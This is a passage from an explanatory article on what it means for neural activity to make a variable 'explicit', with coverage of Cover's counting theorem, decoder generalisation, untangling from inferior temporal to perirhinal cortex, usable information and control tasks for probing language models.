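where N is the number of units plus one for the threshold, and binom(P−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from P−1. The formula assumes that the patterns have no special alignments. With two units, no three patterns may lie on one line, and with three units, no four may lie in one plane. Cover and Efron trace the geometry behind the count to a theorem that the mathematician Jakob Steiner proved for two and three dimensions in 1826.

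For the four patterns of the two-unit code, N is 3. The sum is 1 + 3 + 3 = 7, and doubling it gives 14, so a linear decoder can reproduce 14 of the 16 labellings. The two it can't reproduce are "same or different" and the same division with the labels swapped. With *c* added, N is 4, the sum is 1 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 8, and the decoder can reproduce all 16.

The number 14 can be derived by starting with three of the patterns, 00, 01 and 10. A line can produce all eight labellings of these three. For six of the labellings, the line can pass through 11, so moving it slightly one way or the other puts 11 in either group. The other two labellings separate 00 from 01 and 10, and any line that does this puts 11 in the group with 01 and 10. The total is therefore 6 × 2 + 2 = 14. The same reasoning for any number of patterns gives the rule C(P+1,N) = C(P,N) + C(P,N−1), from which the general formula follows.

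Whenever P is no larger than N, the decoder can reproduce every labelling. Suppose an investigator records one response from 200 neurons to each of 100 pictures, then labels each picture "heads" or "tails" by tossing a coin. Unless the responses are specially aligned, some linear decoder will perfectly separate the two groups. The proportion of labellings that a decoder can reproduce falls to half when P is twice N. Cover calls this value of P the natural separating capacity. For 200 neurons it is 402 pictures, and the proportion falls abruptly around it. An approximation in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* gives a proportion of about 99% for 360 pictures and about 1% for 450.

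### New trials, new items and new conditions

A decoder may perfectly separate the responses used to fit it only because there are many units. Investigators therefore have to test it on other data, and what they can conclude depends on how those data differ from the data used to fit it.

The least demanding test uses new *trials*, or fresh responses to the same stimuli. Kriegeskorte and Douglas consider an experiment with one picture of a cat and one of a dog. If a decoder can tell from fresh responses which picture the subject saw, the activity carries information about the pictures. But a decoder using retinal responses would also pass, because the two pictures produce different patterns in the retina. Using more pictures doesn't solve the problem if the decoder is fitted and tested on the same ones. With a weight for every neuron, it can in effect memorise which pictures contain cats,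 and Kriegeskorte and Douglas expect this to work even for the retina.

They argue that showing that a brain area makes "cat" explicit requires the decoder to succeed with new *items*, meaning cats and dogs that were not in the pictures used to fit it. The two-unit code shows how much the choice of test can matter. A linear decoder for *a* and *b* can score 75% on new trials of all four states. But if an investigator fits it perfectly to three states and tests it on the fourth, it will be wrong every time, because no line can classify all four correctly.

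Adding *c* does not make this second test informative. A decoder that correctly classifies three states of the three-unit code can give either answer for the fourth, depending on which boundary the fitting method selects. Testing on new trials is enough here, because the code has only four states and an investigator can include them all. But an investigator cannot show an animal every possible picture of a cat, so claims about "cat" in a brain area depend on generalisation to new items.

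New items may share a flaw with the old ones. If every cat in a collection of photographs is indoors and every dog is outdoors, a decoder could rely on the background and still succeed with new photographs from the collection. Testing it under new *conditions*, with cats outdoors and dogs indoors, would reveal the mistake. Kriegeskorte and Douglas also suggest using artificial images that contain only some of the features that distinguish cats from dogs. For example, if a decoder fitted to natural photographs works on images that show only the shape of the ears, the area probably uses that feature.

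Other experiments test whether a decoder fitted to activity during perception also works when people imagine the same things, or whether a decoder fitted to activity at one moment after a stimulus appears also works at another. Some researchers measure how abstract a representation is by how well a decoder works across conditions. If the decoder fails in the new condition, the variable may still be explicit there, because a decoder with different weights might read it. But a downstream neuron with fixed weights could not read it in both conditions.

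## Recordings that show information changing format

To show that a variable changes format between two brain areas, investigators need to measure both how well a linear decoder predicts the variable in each area and how much information about it each area carries in any format. A difference in linear decoding alone might only mean that one area has lost the information.

Early studies didn't make this comparison. Rolls and Tovee (1995) concluded that the neurons they recorded made explicit which face was in view, but not which of several other stimuli was. They based this conclusion on measures of information and a map of how similar the responses to different stimuli were. Their result is mainly about the amount of information, since neurons that carry little information about a stimulus can't make it explicit in any format.

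Hung and colleagues (2005), in *Fast Readout of Object Identity from Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex*, came closer to the linear definition by fitting decoders to populations of neurons in inferior temporal cortex (IT). The decoders could identify an object's category and the particular object, even when its position or size changed. This shows that IT holds object identity in a format that is easy to decode. But the study didn't measure total information in both IT and an area that sends it input, so it can't show that the format changed while the amount of information stayed the same.

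### Searching for a target

Pagan, Urban and colleagues (2013) reported both measurements in *Signals in inferotemporal and perirhinal cortex suggest an "untangling" of visual target information*. They recorded from IT and from perirhinal cortex, a neighbouring area involved in memory, while macaques searched for a target picture. *The neural mechanisms involved in finding objects and switching between targets* (Rust, 2013) identifies IT as the primary input to perirhinal cortex.

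At the start of each trial, the monkey saw the target picture. It then kept its gaze still while a random number of other pictures (the distractors) appeared one at a time. When the target reappeared, the monkey had to look at a dot on the screen. The experimenters used only four pictures, and each was the target in some blocks of trials and a distractor in others. Pairing each picture on the screen with each possible target gave 16 conditions, four of which were matches.

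The monkey could solve the task only by comparing the picture on the screen with the target it was looking for. To make a decoder do the same, the experimenters compared the four matches with four distractor conditions at a time, chosen so that each picture appeared once on the screen and once as the target. They used all nine possible sets. Within each set, the chance of a match is even if you know only the picture on the screen or only the target. With two pictures instead of four, the task would be the two-unit code, where *a* is the picture on the screen, *b* is the target and "same" means a match.

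An area can receive both pieces of information without making matches linearly separable from distractors. Suppose each neuron's average response is the sum of one part that depends on the picture and another that depends on the target. Over the four matches, the total response includes the part for each picture once and the part for each target once. The same is true over the four distractors, so the totals are equal. Any weighted sum of the neurons' responses therefore has the same average for matches as for distractors, and no threshold on that sum can separate them. The population may still carry complete information about the picture and the target, and so about whether they match.

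Pagan, Simoncelli and Rust (2016) describe the measurements in *Neural Quadratic Discriminant Analysis*. They counted each neuron's spikes from 50 to 220 milliseconds after a picture appeared, a period that always ended before the monkey moved its eyes. They pooled neurons from different sessions into a population of 164 for each area. Pooling removes any noise that neurons share on a particular trial, but the team had found earlier that this noise didn't affect the population's performance.

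Their linear decoder was the *Fisher linear discriminant*, whose weights depend on the difference between the average responses to matches and distractors, adjusted for how the neurons vary together. To estimate the total information, they used a *maximum likelihood* decoder, which picks the answer that makes the observed spike counts more probable. This decoder can have curved boundaries and use differences that don't affect the averages. Its performance is measured as accuracy rather than in bits, and it may underestimate the information if its model of how the responses vary is wrong.

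IT and perirhinal cortex had similar amounts of total information about the task. But a linear decoder applied to IT responses performed significantly worse than a maximum likelihood decoder applied to the same responses. A linear decoder applied to perirhinal responses performed about as well as the maximum likelihood decoder did on IT responses. The information also appeared earlier in IT. Pagan and colleagues concluded that perirhinal cortex untangles information it receives from IT. The timing and the anatomy fit this conclusion, although recordings from two areas can't rule out that a third area untangles the information and sends the result to perirhinal cortex.

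The contrast is a matter of degree. By Cover's count, a linear decoder with 164 neurons can separate eight average responses into any two groups, unless the responses are specially aligned. Purely additive responses would be, but Pagan and colleagues note that IT already contains some linearly separable information about matches, so its responses are not purely additive. Presumably the linear decoder does badly on IT because the non-additive part of the response is small compared with the variation from trial to trial.

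Roth and Rust (2018), in *Inferotemporal cortex multiplexes behaviorally-relevant target match signals and visual representations*, also found a linearly separable match signal in IT. The two monkeys in the study searched for objects that could appear at different positions and sizes and against different backgrounds. Match information can therefore be explicit in IT, not only in perirhinal cortex.

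*Short-Term Memory Trace in Rapidly Adapting Synapses of Inferior Temporal Cortex* reports a difference in the opposite direction. It measured *d′*, the distance between the average signals for matches and non-matches divided by their spread. This was 1.02 for 35 neurons in area TE, a part of IT, and 0.72 for perirhinal neurons, which suggested that signals separate in TE become mixed in perirhinal cortex. The two results can both be correct because they assume different ways of reading out the signal. This analysis compared the population's average response with a single threshold. If some neurons fire more for matches and others fire less, their effects cancel out in the average, but a linear decoder can give them weights of opposite sign.

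### From differences in spread to differences in average

The 2013 model explains the untangling by combining IT neurons whose responses are related differently for matches and distractors. The two-unit code is an extreme case. Across the two "same" states, *a* and *b* rise and fall together, and across the two "different" states, one rises as the other falls. Neither unit's average distinguishes the two cases, but subtracting one unit from the other gives values that are more spread out in one case than in the other:

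| Variable | States (a, b) | a − b | (a − b)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| same | 00 and 11 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| different | 01 and 10 | −1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

The average of a − b is 0 in both rows, so a linear decoder can't use a − b to tell them apart. Squaring a − b removes the sign and turns the difference in spread into a difference in average, which gives the comparison unit *d*.

Pagan, Simoncelli and Rust applied this idea to the recordings in *Maximum Variance Differentiation (MVD) explains the transformation from IT to Perirhinal cortex*. They first removed the information that a linear decoder could extract from IT. They then found the weighted sums of the remaining activity whose spread differed most between matches and distractors, and squared those sums. A linear decoder applied to the results performed far better than one applied directly to IT, and came close to the best performance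 possible for the IT population. Most of IT's information about matches therefore seems to lie in the spread of its responses. This method calculates the combinations directly, while the 2013 model needed a brute-force search to find them.

The 2016 version adds the squared terms to an ordinary linear decoder:

f(r) = Σ λᵢ(eᵢ · r)² + m · r + k

Here *r* is the list of neural responses, and m · r + k is a linear decoder with weights *m* and a constant *k*. Each *eᵢ* is another set of weights used to sum the responses, and *λᵢ* determines how much the square of that sum contributes. The sign of f(r) gives the answer. One layer of neurons could compute and square the sums, and another neuron could add them up. The *energy model* of complex cells in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, also uses squaring.

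This decoder significantly outperformed a linear decoder for IT (p = 0.022). It did nearly as well as the maximum likelihood decoder for IT and about as well as a linear decoder for perirhinal cortex. Pagan and colleagues also tried other ways of choosing the sums, and fitted the best nonlinearity to each sum. On average, 164 random sums did no better than the linear decoder, and 1,000 did only slightly better. About 14,000 squared random sums could match the full quadratic decoder exactly, because that is enough to reproduce every term in its formula. Choosing the right sums therefore greatly reduces the number of neurons needed.

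This is good evidence that a simple circuit could produce the change in format, but weaker evidence that perirhinal neurons calculate squares. The investigators chose the weights using the correct answers, and other circuits could reach the same accuracy. They proposed a learning rule that neurons might use to find suitable weights, but it also requires a signal indicating which pictures are matches.

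The untangling takes time to develop in perirhinal cortex after a picture appears. According to *The Neural Mechanisms Underlying Visual Target Search* (2015), Pagan's doctoral thesis, a model that responds instantly to IT's activity accounts for this delay, because IT's own activity changes over the same period. Neuroscientists usually attribute such delays to loops in which neurons repeatedly influence one another, which would also explain it.

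### A threshold that loses information and helps a linear decoder

In the search experiments, the amount of information stayed about the same while its format changed. *Representational untangling by the firing rate nonlinearity in V1 simple cells* (Gáspár, Polack and colleagues, 2019) describes a case in which the amount of information and its linear decodability change in opposite directions. A *simple cell* in V1 responds best to stripes at a particular angle and position. Its inputs change its *membrane potential*, the voltage across its outer membrane, and it fires only when this voltage exceeds a threshold. Researchers can therefore compare two carriers of information in the same cells, the membrane potential before the threshold and the firing after it.

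The variable is the orientation of a striped pattern, which is hard to decode because the pattern's *phase*, the position of its light and dark stripes, also varies. Suppose stripes at a cell's preferred angle raise its voltage by 10 units when the light stripes are in the right place and lower it by 10 when the dark stripes are there. Stripes at another angle raise or lower it by only 2. If both phases are equally common, the average voltage change is zero at either angle. But if the cell fires in proportion to any rise and ignores any drop, its average output is 5 for the preferred angle and 1 for the other. The threshold, like squaring, has turned a difference in spread into a difference in average.

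This step can't add information, and it loses some, because every voltage below the threshold produces a rate of zero. Above the threshold, different voltages still produce different rates.

Gáspár and colleagues tested the effect in a simulation of 500 simple cells with noise added to their voltages. A linear decoder assigned each pattern to one of ten ranges of orientation, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. With the phase fixed, the decoder was right about 87% of the time, even when the threshold was so low that the firing rates were equivalent to the voltages. With the phase varying, its accuracy at that threshold fell to chance. To measure the total information available, they also built a decoder that used an exact description of how the simulation produced its responses.

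As they raised the threshold, the second decoder became steadily less accurate, as expected when information is lost. The linear decoder improved at first, then declined as more cells fell silent. At a very high threshold, no cell fired and both decoders performed at chance. Linear decoding was therefore best at an intermediate threshold, which depended on measurable properties of the cells, such as how much their voltages varied.

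In recordings from inside V1 cells in awake mice, the thresholds were close to the values the model predicted would be best for linear decoding. If V1 only had to pass on as much information about orientation as possible, one would expect much lower thresholds. The match supports the idea that the early visual system already reformats information, but it doesn't prove that the thresholds have this purpose. Higher thresholds also save energy, for instance, by reducing the number of spikes.

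### Keeping position while recognising the object

In *Explicit information for category-orthogonal object properties increases along the ventral stream*, Hong and colleagues (2016) found that linear decoding of properties such as an object's position, size and pose improves along the ventral stream, the series of visual areas from V1 through V4 to IT that supports object recognition. These properties are "category-orthogonal" because they can vary independently of the object's category. Linear decoding of object identity also improves along the stream, and one explanation is that each area discards more of the information irrelevant to identity. The finding is evidence against this explanation, which predicts that decoding of position, size and pose should get worse in later areas.

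The retina already has all the visual information about position, so later processing improves only its format. In a complicated scene, a retinal cell responds to the background as readily as to the object, so no fixed weighting of retinal responses gives a chair's position in every scene. Recognising which parts of the image belong to the chair helps to locate it.

Testing for such information requires pictures in which several properties vary independently. *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure* (2024) uses recordings from V4 and IT in two macaques that viewed 64 objects in eight categories. Six properties of each object varied continuously, including its size, position and angle. One possible task for a linear decoder is to separate chairs on the left of the screen from chairs on the right, which it can't do by recognising the category alone.

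A population can keep both identity and position easy to read by *factorising* them, so that each changes the activity in a different direction. *Invariance* means that a property has little or no effect on the activity. With two objects, two positions and two units, the difference looks like this:

| Object and position | Invariant code | Factorised code |
|---|---|---|
| cup, left | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
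| cup, right | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| chair, left | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| chair, right | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

A linear decoder can read the object from the left-hand unit in both codes, but only the factorised code retains the object's position. The directions can be patterns across a whole population in which most neurons respond to both properties, and don't have to correspond to single neurons.

Factorisation for position can be measured as the share of position-related variation in neural activity that lies outside the directions in which other properties change that activity. In recordings from 128 sites in V4 and 128 in IT, both factorisation and invariance were greater in IT than in V4. To test the importance of factorisation, a computer analysis rotated the differences between responses to different objects towards the directions in which responses to the same object varied. This left average firing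 rates and invariance unchanged but made a linear decoder much less accurate at identifying objects. Invariance alone therefore accounts for only part of IT's performance.

Artificial networks that factorise an object's pose and the camera's viewpoint more strongly tend to predict brain activity better. Greater invariance is associated with better predictions for lighting and background, but not for pose and viewpoint. These are correlations across many networks, so they don't establish that factorisation causes the better predictions.

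A factorised code doesn't make every variable easy to read. In the two-unit code, *a* and *b* are perfectly factorised, but no linear decoder can tell whether they match. Similarly, if a brain area encoded the picture on the screen and the target in separate directions, a linear decoder could read each of them but not whether they match.

### Do later areas read the linear format?

If a linear decoder performs as well as the best nonlinear one, a downstream area could use a simple reader without losing accuracy. In *Latent computing by biological neural networks*, Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues (2025) argue that brains can often encode information in a way that allows this. They studied models in which a few underlying variables drive the activity of many connected neurons. For a broad class of these networks, they prove that a linear readout of the neurons can approximate any smooth function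 of the variables, however nonlinear. A linear readout may need K + 1 variables where a nonlinear one needs K. Similarly, the two-unit code needed the third unit *c* for a linear decoder to read "same or different".

The theorem concerns what networks can do if their connections are suitably adjusted. It doesn't show that every brain area has such connections. The IT recordings are a clear case in which a nonlinear decoder extracts more information than a linear one. Dinc and colleagues warn that a variable decoded from an area may only be correlated with the intermediate results of some other computation.

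An animal's mistakes give more direct evidence about whether later brain areas use a signal. Roth and Rust fitted a linear decoder to IT activity on trials that the monkeys got right, then applied it to pairs of correct and incorrect trials from the same condition. The decoder's output reflected the monkeys' errors. Because the condition was the same within each pair, what was on the screen and which target the monkey was looking for can't alone explain the difference. However, a lapse of attention could weaken the signal in IT and separately cause the mistake, so the result doesn't prove that a later area uses this signal.

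The same approach can detect nonlinear decoding. If an animal's brain uses the products of pairs of neural responses, chance variations in those products should help predict the animal's choices, and the more informative products should predict them better. Recordings from V1 in monkeys judging oriented patterns fit this prediction. Nonlinear decoding of V1 activity is biologically plausible because signals from V1 pass through several layers of neurons before a decision.

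Brain damage allows a more direct test of whether an area matters for a task. Monkeys with surgical damage to perirhinal cortex performed normally on visual tasks that a linear readout of the ventral stream should be able to solve. *When the ventral visual stream is not enough* (Bonnen, Yamins and Wagner) reports that people with an intact perirhinal cortex can outperform a linear readout of neural recordings. Both results make sense if perirhinal cortex is needed only when the ventral stream carries the relevant variable in a form that a linear readout can't recover. But the recordings include only a small fraction of the neurons, so some of the human advantage may come from information that the recordings missed.

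## How the choice of decoder changes the answer

In the search experiments, a linear decoder recovered only part of the information about matches in IT, while a maximum likelihood decoder recovered more from the same responses. How explicit IT makes a match therefore depends on the decoder. Any claim that a carrier makes a variable explicit likewise depends on the family of decoders that the investigator allows, though this family often goes unstated.

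### From single units to deep networks

Each decoder in the smallest family compares one unit's activity with a threshold. This suits a downstream reader with one strong input. A sparse weighted sum combines the activity of a few units, which is more realistic for a neuron. Baker and colleagues note that neural connections are typically sparse, so a decoder that can put a weight on every unit may be too powerful. Using the full family of weighted sums means assuming that some neuron could receive all the relevant activity.

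Other families of decoders compute more than a weighted sum. A radial basis function assumes a neuron that responds most strongly to one preferred pattern. A quadratic decoder also weights the products of pairs of responses, which assumes either an extra layer of neurons or neurons that can multiply their inputs. A deep network can approximate almost any function, so using one assumes only that the reader has enough layers, units and training.

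The table shows which decoder families can read "same or different" without error from three versions of the two-unit code. All three versions carry exactly 1 bit about this distinction.

| Decoders allowed | *a* and *b* | *a*, *b* and *c* | *a* and *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit and a threshold | No | No | Yes |
| Weighted sums of up to two units | No | No | Yes |
| Weighted sums of any number of units | No | Yes | Yes |
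| One radial basis function | No | Yes | Yes |
| Quadratic decoders | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deep networks | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These families can't simply be ranked from weak to strong. Rotating the square formed by the four states of *a* and *b* by 45 degrees gives one new unit that carries the difference *a* − *b* and another that carries the sum *a* + *b*, apart from a change of scale. The rotation preserves the distances between the states and everything that a weighted sum of both units can extract. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, value descriptions that ignore such rotations because these descriptions allow comparisons between brains whose individual neurons don't correspond.

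However, the rotation changes what a decoder with only one input can read. Reading *a* used to take one unit and now takes both. Neither unit alone used to carry any information about "same or different", but now the difference unit carries all of it, because its value is zero for "same" and either positive or negative for "different". A neuron that responded only when this unit was near zero could read the variable, although no weighted sum of both units can.

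If there is no limit on the decoder, anything that holds full information about a variable makes that variable explicit. By this standard, the retina makes object identity explicit, and an encrypted file makes its contents explicit to anyone who can apply the key.

The two-unit code is a small cipher. Suppose a woman wants to send the message "same" or "different". She tosses a coin to choose *b* and shares the result with the recipient in advance. She then sends *a*, set equal to *b* for "same" and opposite to it for "different". An eavesdropper who sees only *a* has 0 bits about the message, so no decoder can do better than chance. In RSA, a widely used form of encryption, the scrambled text and the published key together determine the message, so an eavesdropper has all the information and lacks only the computing power to extract it.

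### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, put the family of decoders into the measure of information itself. They call the result *predictive V-information*, after their symbol for the family. With F for the family, C for the carrier and V for the variable, as before, the definition is

I_F(C → V) = H_F(V|∅) − H_F(V|C)

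H_F(V|C) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[c](v) that decoders f in F can approach

Here f[c](v) is the probability that decoder f gives to the correct value v when the carrier is in state c. The *log loss*, −log₂ f[c](v), is 0 if that probability is 1 and 1 bit if it is one half, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. H_F(V|∅) is the lowest average loss that decoders in the family can achieve without access to the carrier. Usable information is therefore the amount by which access to the carrier reduces this lowest average loss.

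Xu and colleagues require every family to allow *optional ignorance*, meaning that a decoder must be able to make the same prediction whatever the carrier's state. A weighted sum does this when its weights are zero. The requirement ensures that usable information is never negative, because a decoder can ignore the carrier when using it wouldn't improve the prediction.

If the family contains every possible decoder, usable information equals mutual information. If it contains only linear predictions with Gaussian error of fixed variance, usable information is proportional to the share of variance explained by linear regression. Mutual information and explained variance, which investigators often treat as rival measures, therefore come from the same formula applied to different families of decoders.

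Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase with processing. Decrypting a message adds no mutual information about its topic, but it makes the topic much easier to predict for a reader that can handle only ordinary language. Usable information can also be asymmetric. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but no one knows a fast general method for recovering them from the product on an ordinary computer. For a reader with limited time, the primes therefore provide far more usable information about the product than the product does about the primes.

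Limiting the family of decoders also makes usable information easier to estimate. Mutual information between high-dimensional variables is hard to estimate from samples. For usable information, Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error that typically shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so four times as much data halves the bound. The bound is looser for more complex families, because their decoders can fit chance patterns in the data.

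The definition depends only on whether the family contains a good decoder, not on whether a system could find it. Suppose a family includes one decoder for every possible key to a cipher. If the sender always uses the same key, one of these decoders decodes every message, so the contents are fully usable under the formula, even for someone who doesn't know which decoder that is. A family meant to describe an eavesdropper therefore has to exclude decoders with the right key built in.

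### Why 75% accuracy can mean 0 bits

*Logistic* decoders are a common choice of family for the two-unit code. Each computes a weighted sum z = w₁a + w₂b + k and converts it into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−z), that the units differ. The probability is above one half when z is positive and below it when z is negative.

In the four states, z equals k, w₂ + k, w₁ + k and w₁ + w₂ + k. The first and last values, which belong to the "same" states, always add up to the same total as the two middle values, which belong to the "different" states. A good decoder would need the first pair to be negative and the second pair to be positive. Since the totals are equal, any shift in z towards the correct answer in some states requires an equal total shift towards the wrong answer in others. A shift towards the wrong answer raises log loss more than an equal shift towards the correct answer lowers it. The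 best logistic decoder therefore sets all its weights to zero and gives a probability of 0.5 every time. Its loss is 1 bit, the same as without the carrier, so the usable information is 0 bits.

But a weighted sum with a threshold can classify three of the four states correctly. The table shows the probability assigned to the correct answer by each of two decoders with this accuracy. The first is logistic, with *z* = 2*a* + 2*b* − 1. The second applies a threshold to *a* + *b*, then assigns each answer a probability equal to how often that answer occurs with the resulting output.

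| a | b | Correct answer | Logistic decoder | Threshold with fitted probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | same | 0.73 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | different | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0 | different | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1 | same | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| | | Average loss | 1.44 bits | 0.69 bits |

Both decoders are right three times and wrong once, so their accuracy is the same. Log loss also depends on confidence, and the logistic decoder is so confident in its one wrong answer that it does worse than constant guessing. The threshold decoder is less confident when it answers "different", because that answer is right only two times in three. A family of such decoders extracts about 0.31 bits. The figure of 0 bits therefore applies to logistic decoders, not to every decoder that starts from a weighted sum, so calling a decoder "linear" doesn't fully specify the family.

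The same calculation can give a value for each state. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses this *pointwise* version, which can be negative even though the average cannot. For the threshold decoder, the value for state 11 is about −0.58 bits, because a guess made without seeing the state would have given the correct answer a higher probability.

Adding the product unit *c* removes the conflict between the scores. With z = 10a + 10b − 20c − 5, the logistic decoder gives every correct answer a probability of about 0.993, for a loss of 0.01 bits. Larger weights bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, so the usable information rises from 0 bits to 1 bit, while the mutual information stays the same.

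### Control tasks

Investigators can measure how much of the computation the decoder does, instead of choosing one family of decoders. This became important in research on language models in the late 2010s, when probes of many kinds reached high accuracy on grammatical properties. A powerful enough probe can learn a task from any representation that preserves its input. Similarly, Cover's count shows that a decoder with many weights can reproduce arbitrary labels.

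Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. They then gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. For example, "run" might have the label "adjective" in every sentence. No rule of grammar helps with this *control task*, so a probe has to memorise each word's label. They defined *selectivity* as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

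| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes have similar accuracy, but the large nonlinear one can memorise random labels almost as well as it can identify parts of speech. Shrinking its hidden layer reduced memorisation with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was then the most popular way to constrain probes, but it did not reliably help.

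Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one seems more explicit. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes the identity of each word easier to read, which helps with both part-of-speech tagging and the control task.

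This explanation also reveals a weakness in the measure. The random labels depend on word identity, so accuracy on the control task reflects how the carrier encodes word identity as well as the probe's ability to memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran into this problem with a method that prompts the language model itself for the label. The method scored 74.48% on a control task, which would have made it the least selective in the comparison, although other tests suggested otherwise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity to show that a representation genuinely encodes a property. That claim is too strong, because selectivity also rises when word identity becomes harder to read.

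The ELMo results are old, but researchers still adapt the method to newer models. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will yield the right answer when copied into another run. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. Two controls test for this shortcut. The first gives all states at a position the same random label, and the second shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The probes beat the second control in all 50 cases. The average advantage was 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

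### Costs and curves

Hewitt and Liang also found that training their part-of-speech probes on fewer sentences made them more selective, which suggests that a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a list of random labels. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, used a measure that accounts for the effort of learning. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the carrier's states, but only Alice has the labels, which she must send to Bob in as few bits as possible.

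In the *online code*, Alice sends the first block of labels without any predictions. Both of them then fit the same decoder to that block and use it to encode the next one, and they refit it as more labels arrive. *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021), which uses the measure to check how hard personal attributes are to extract from text representations, gives the total length as

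L = t₁ · log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probability assigned by the decoder fitted to the first i blocks. The sum runs over all the later blocks. Each wrong or hesitant prediction adds to the length, so a decoder that needs many examples costs more than one that learns quickly, even if both end up equally accurate.

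Suppose Alice has to send 1,000 labels for the two-unit code, starting with a block of 50 that takes 50 bits. If the decoders are logistic and the carrier is *a* and *b*, each later label takes about 1 bit, so the total is about 1,000 bits. If *c* is added to the carrier, the total stays close to 50 bits, because the first 50 examples almost certainly include all four states and a decoder fitted to them predicts the other 950 labels almost perfectly.

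The *variational code*, an alternative to the online code, directly counts the bits needed to describe the decoder as well as those needed to correct its errors. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that online codes usually give much tighter estimates. Both codes depend on the family of decoders, because the sender and receiver have to agree on what kind of decoder to fit.

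Tiago Pimentel and colleagues proposed in 2020 that researchers plot probes' accuracy against their complexity and report the best trade-offs. The plot shows how much accuracy improves as complexity increases. *DCI-ES* (2022), a framework for scoring learned representations, turns a similar curve into a single *explicitness* score. It plots the lowest test loss at each decoder capacity. The lowest point on the curve shows how much information the best decoder can extract. The area between the curve and that lowest loss shows how much capacity decoders need to extract it, so a smaller area means a more explicit variable.

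For the two-unit code, one can give three families of logistic decoders capacities of 1, 2 and 3, join their losses with straight lines and calculate the area underneath:

| Carrier | One unit | Weighted sums | Quadratic | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* and *b* | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1.5 |
| *a*, *b* and *c* | 0.69 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0.34 |
| *a* and *d* | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 |

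The losses all reach zero, so the carriers are equally informative, but the areas under their loss curves rank them by how easily a decoder can read the variable. Marr's definition lacked such a measure of degree. However, the areas depend on the order of the decoder families and the spacing between them. If two curves cross, a different spacing can reverse the ranking, so the full curves are safer evidence than the areas.

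### Where should the limit come from?

Kriegeskorte and Wei describe the linear decoder as a simple, biologically plausible reader. This approach, which DiCarlo and Cox also defend, limits the decoder to what one neuron can do. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, object to imposing such a limit in advance. They accept that linear codes are useful and that evolution may have favoured them for important features. But the brain is itself a deep network, and populations of neurons can compute with features that no linear decoder could read. They argue that experiments should determine how complex the brain's codes are.

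Pohl and colleagues recommend a powerful decoder, with precautions against overfitting, when the aim is only to measure how much information a carrier holds. They see a reason to restrict the decoder when the aim is to model how the brain itself reads out that information, but the restriction is then a hypothesis about the brain's readout.

Behaviour can test whether a decoder models the brain's reader. Suppose a person sees a line tilted 30 degrees and reports 25. Such a decoder should often give 25 degrees for the activity on that trial, unless the error arose at a later stage. In one experiment that Pohl and colleagues cite, a deep network applied to V1 activity predicted how monkeys would classify orientations, even when the same stimulus was repeated.

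That result supports a link between V1 activity and the choice, but it doesn't show what the next brain area can read from V1. A deep decoder may imitate all the processing between V1 and the monkey's response. Its complexity then reflects all of that processing, and the next area does only the first part of it.

Pohl and colleagues are right that linear decodability shouldn't be a condition for *representing* a variable, because a brain can use information that takes several steps to extract. But "explicit" is supposed to distinguish IT from the retina, and it can't if the decoder is allowed to do everything the brain can do. The single-neuron approach keeps the distinction by allowing only one step. Its weakness is that it assumes one step is a weighted sum of all the recorded activity. Kirsh's constant-time criterion has the same weakness, because it doesn't define what a reader can do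 in one step.

The better limit on the decoder is therefore one step of computation by the neurons that receive the carrier, with experiments determining what that step can include. Until those experiments exist, a result from a linear decoder is best reported as showing only what a linear decoder can read out. Researchers who test a network by changing its activations face the same problem, because they have to decide which alignment maps to allow.

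### One pattern, many contents

The choice of decoder also affects which variable an investigator says the carrier represents. A simple cell in V1 responds to a bright patch beside a dark one. Baker and colleagues point out that its activity correlates with an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a small element of texture. An investigator might successfully fit a decoder for each of these. But the investigator chooses the decoder's label, so its success doesn't show which of the three the brain treats the activity as representing.

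More powerful families of decoders make more such attributions possible. Of the seven yes-or-no questions about *a* and *b*, a single unit with a threshold can answer two, a weighted sum can answer six, and a quadratic decoder can answer all seven. If every variable that a decoder in the family can read counts as part of the carrier's content, enlarging the family adds content without changing the system.

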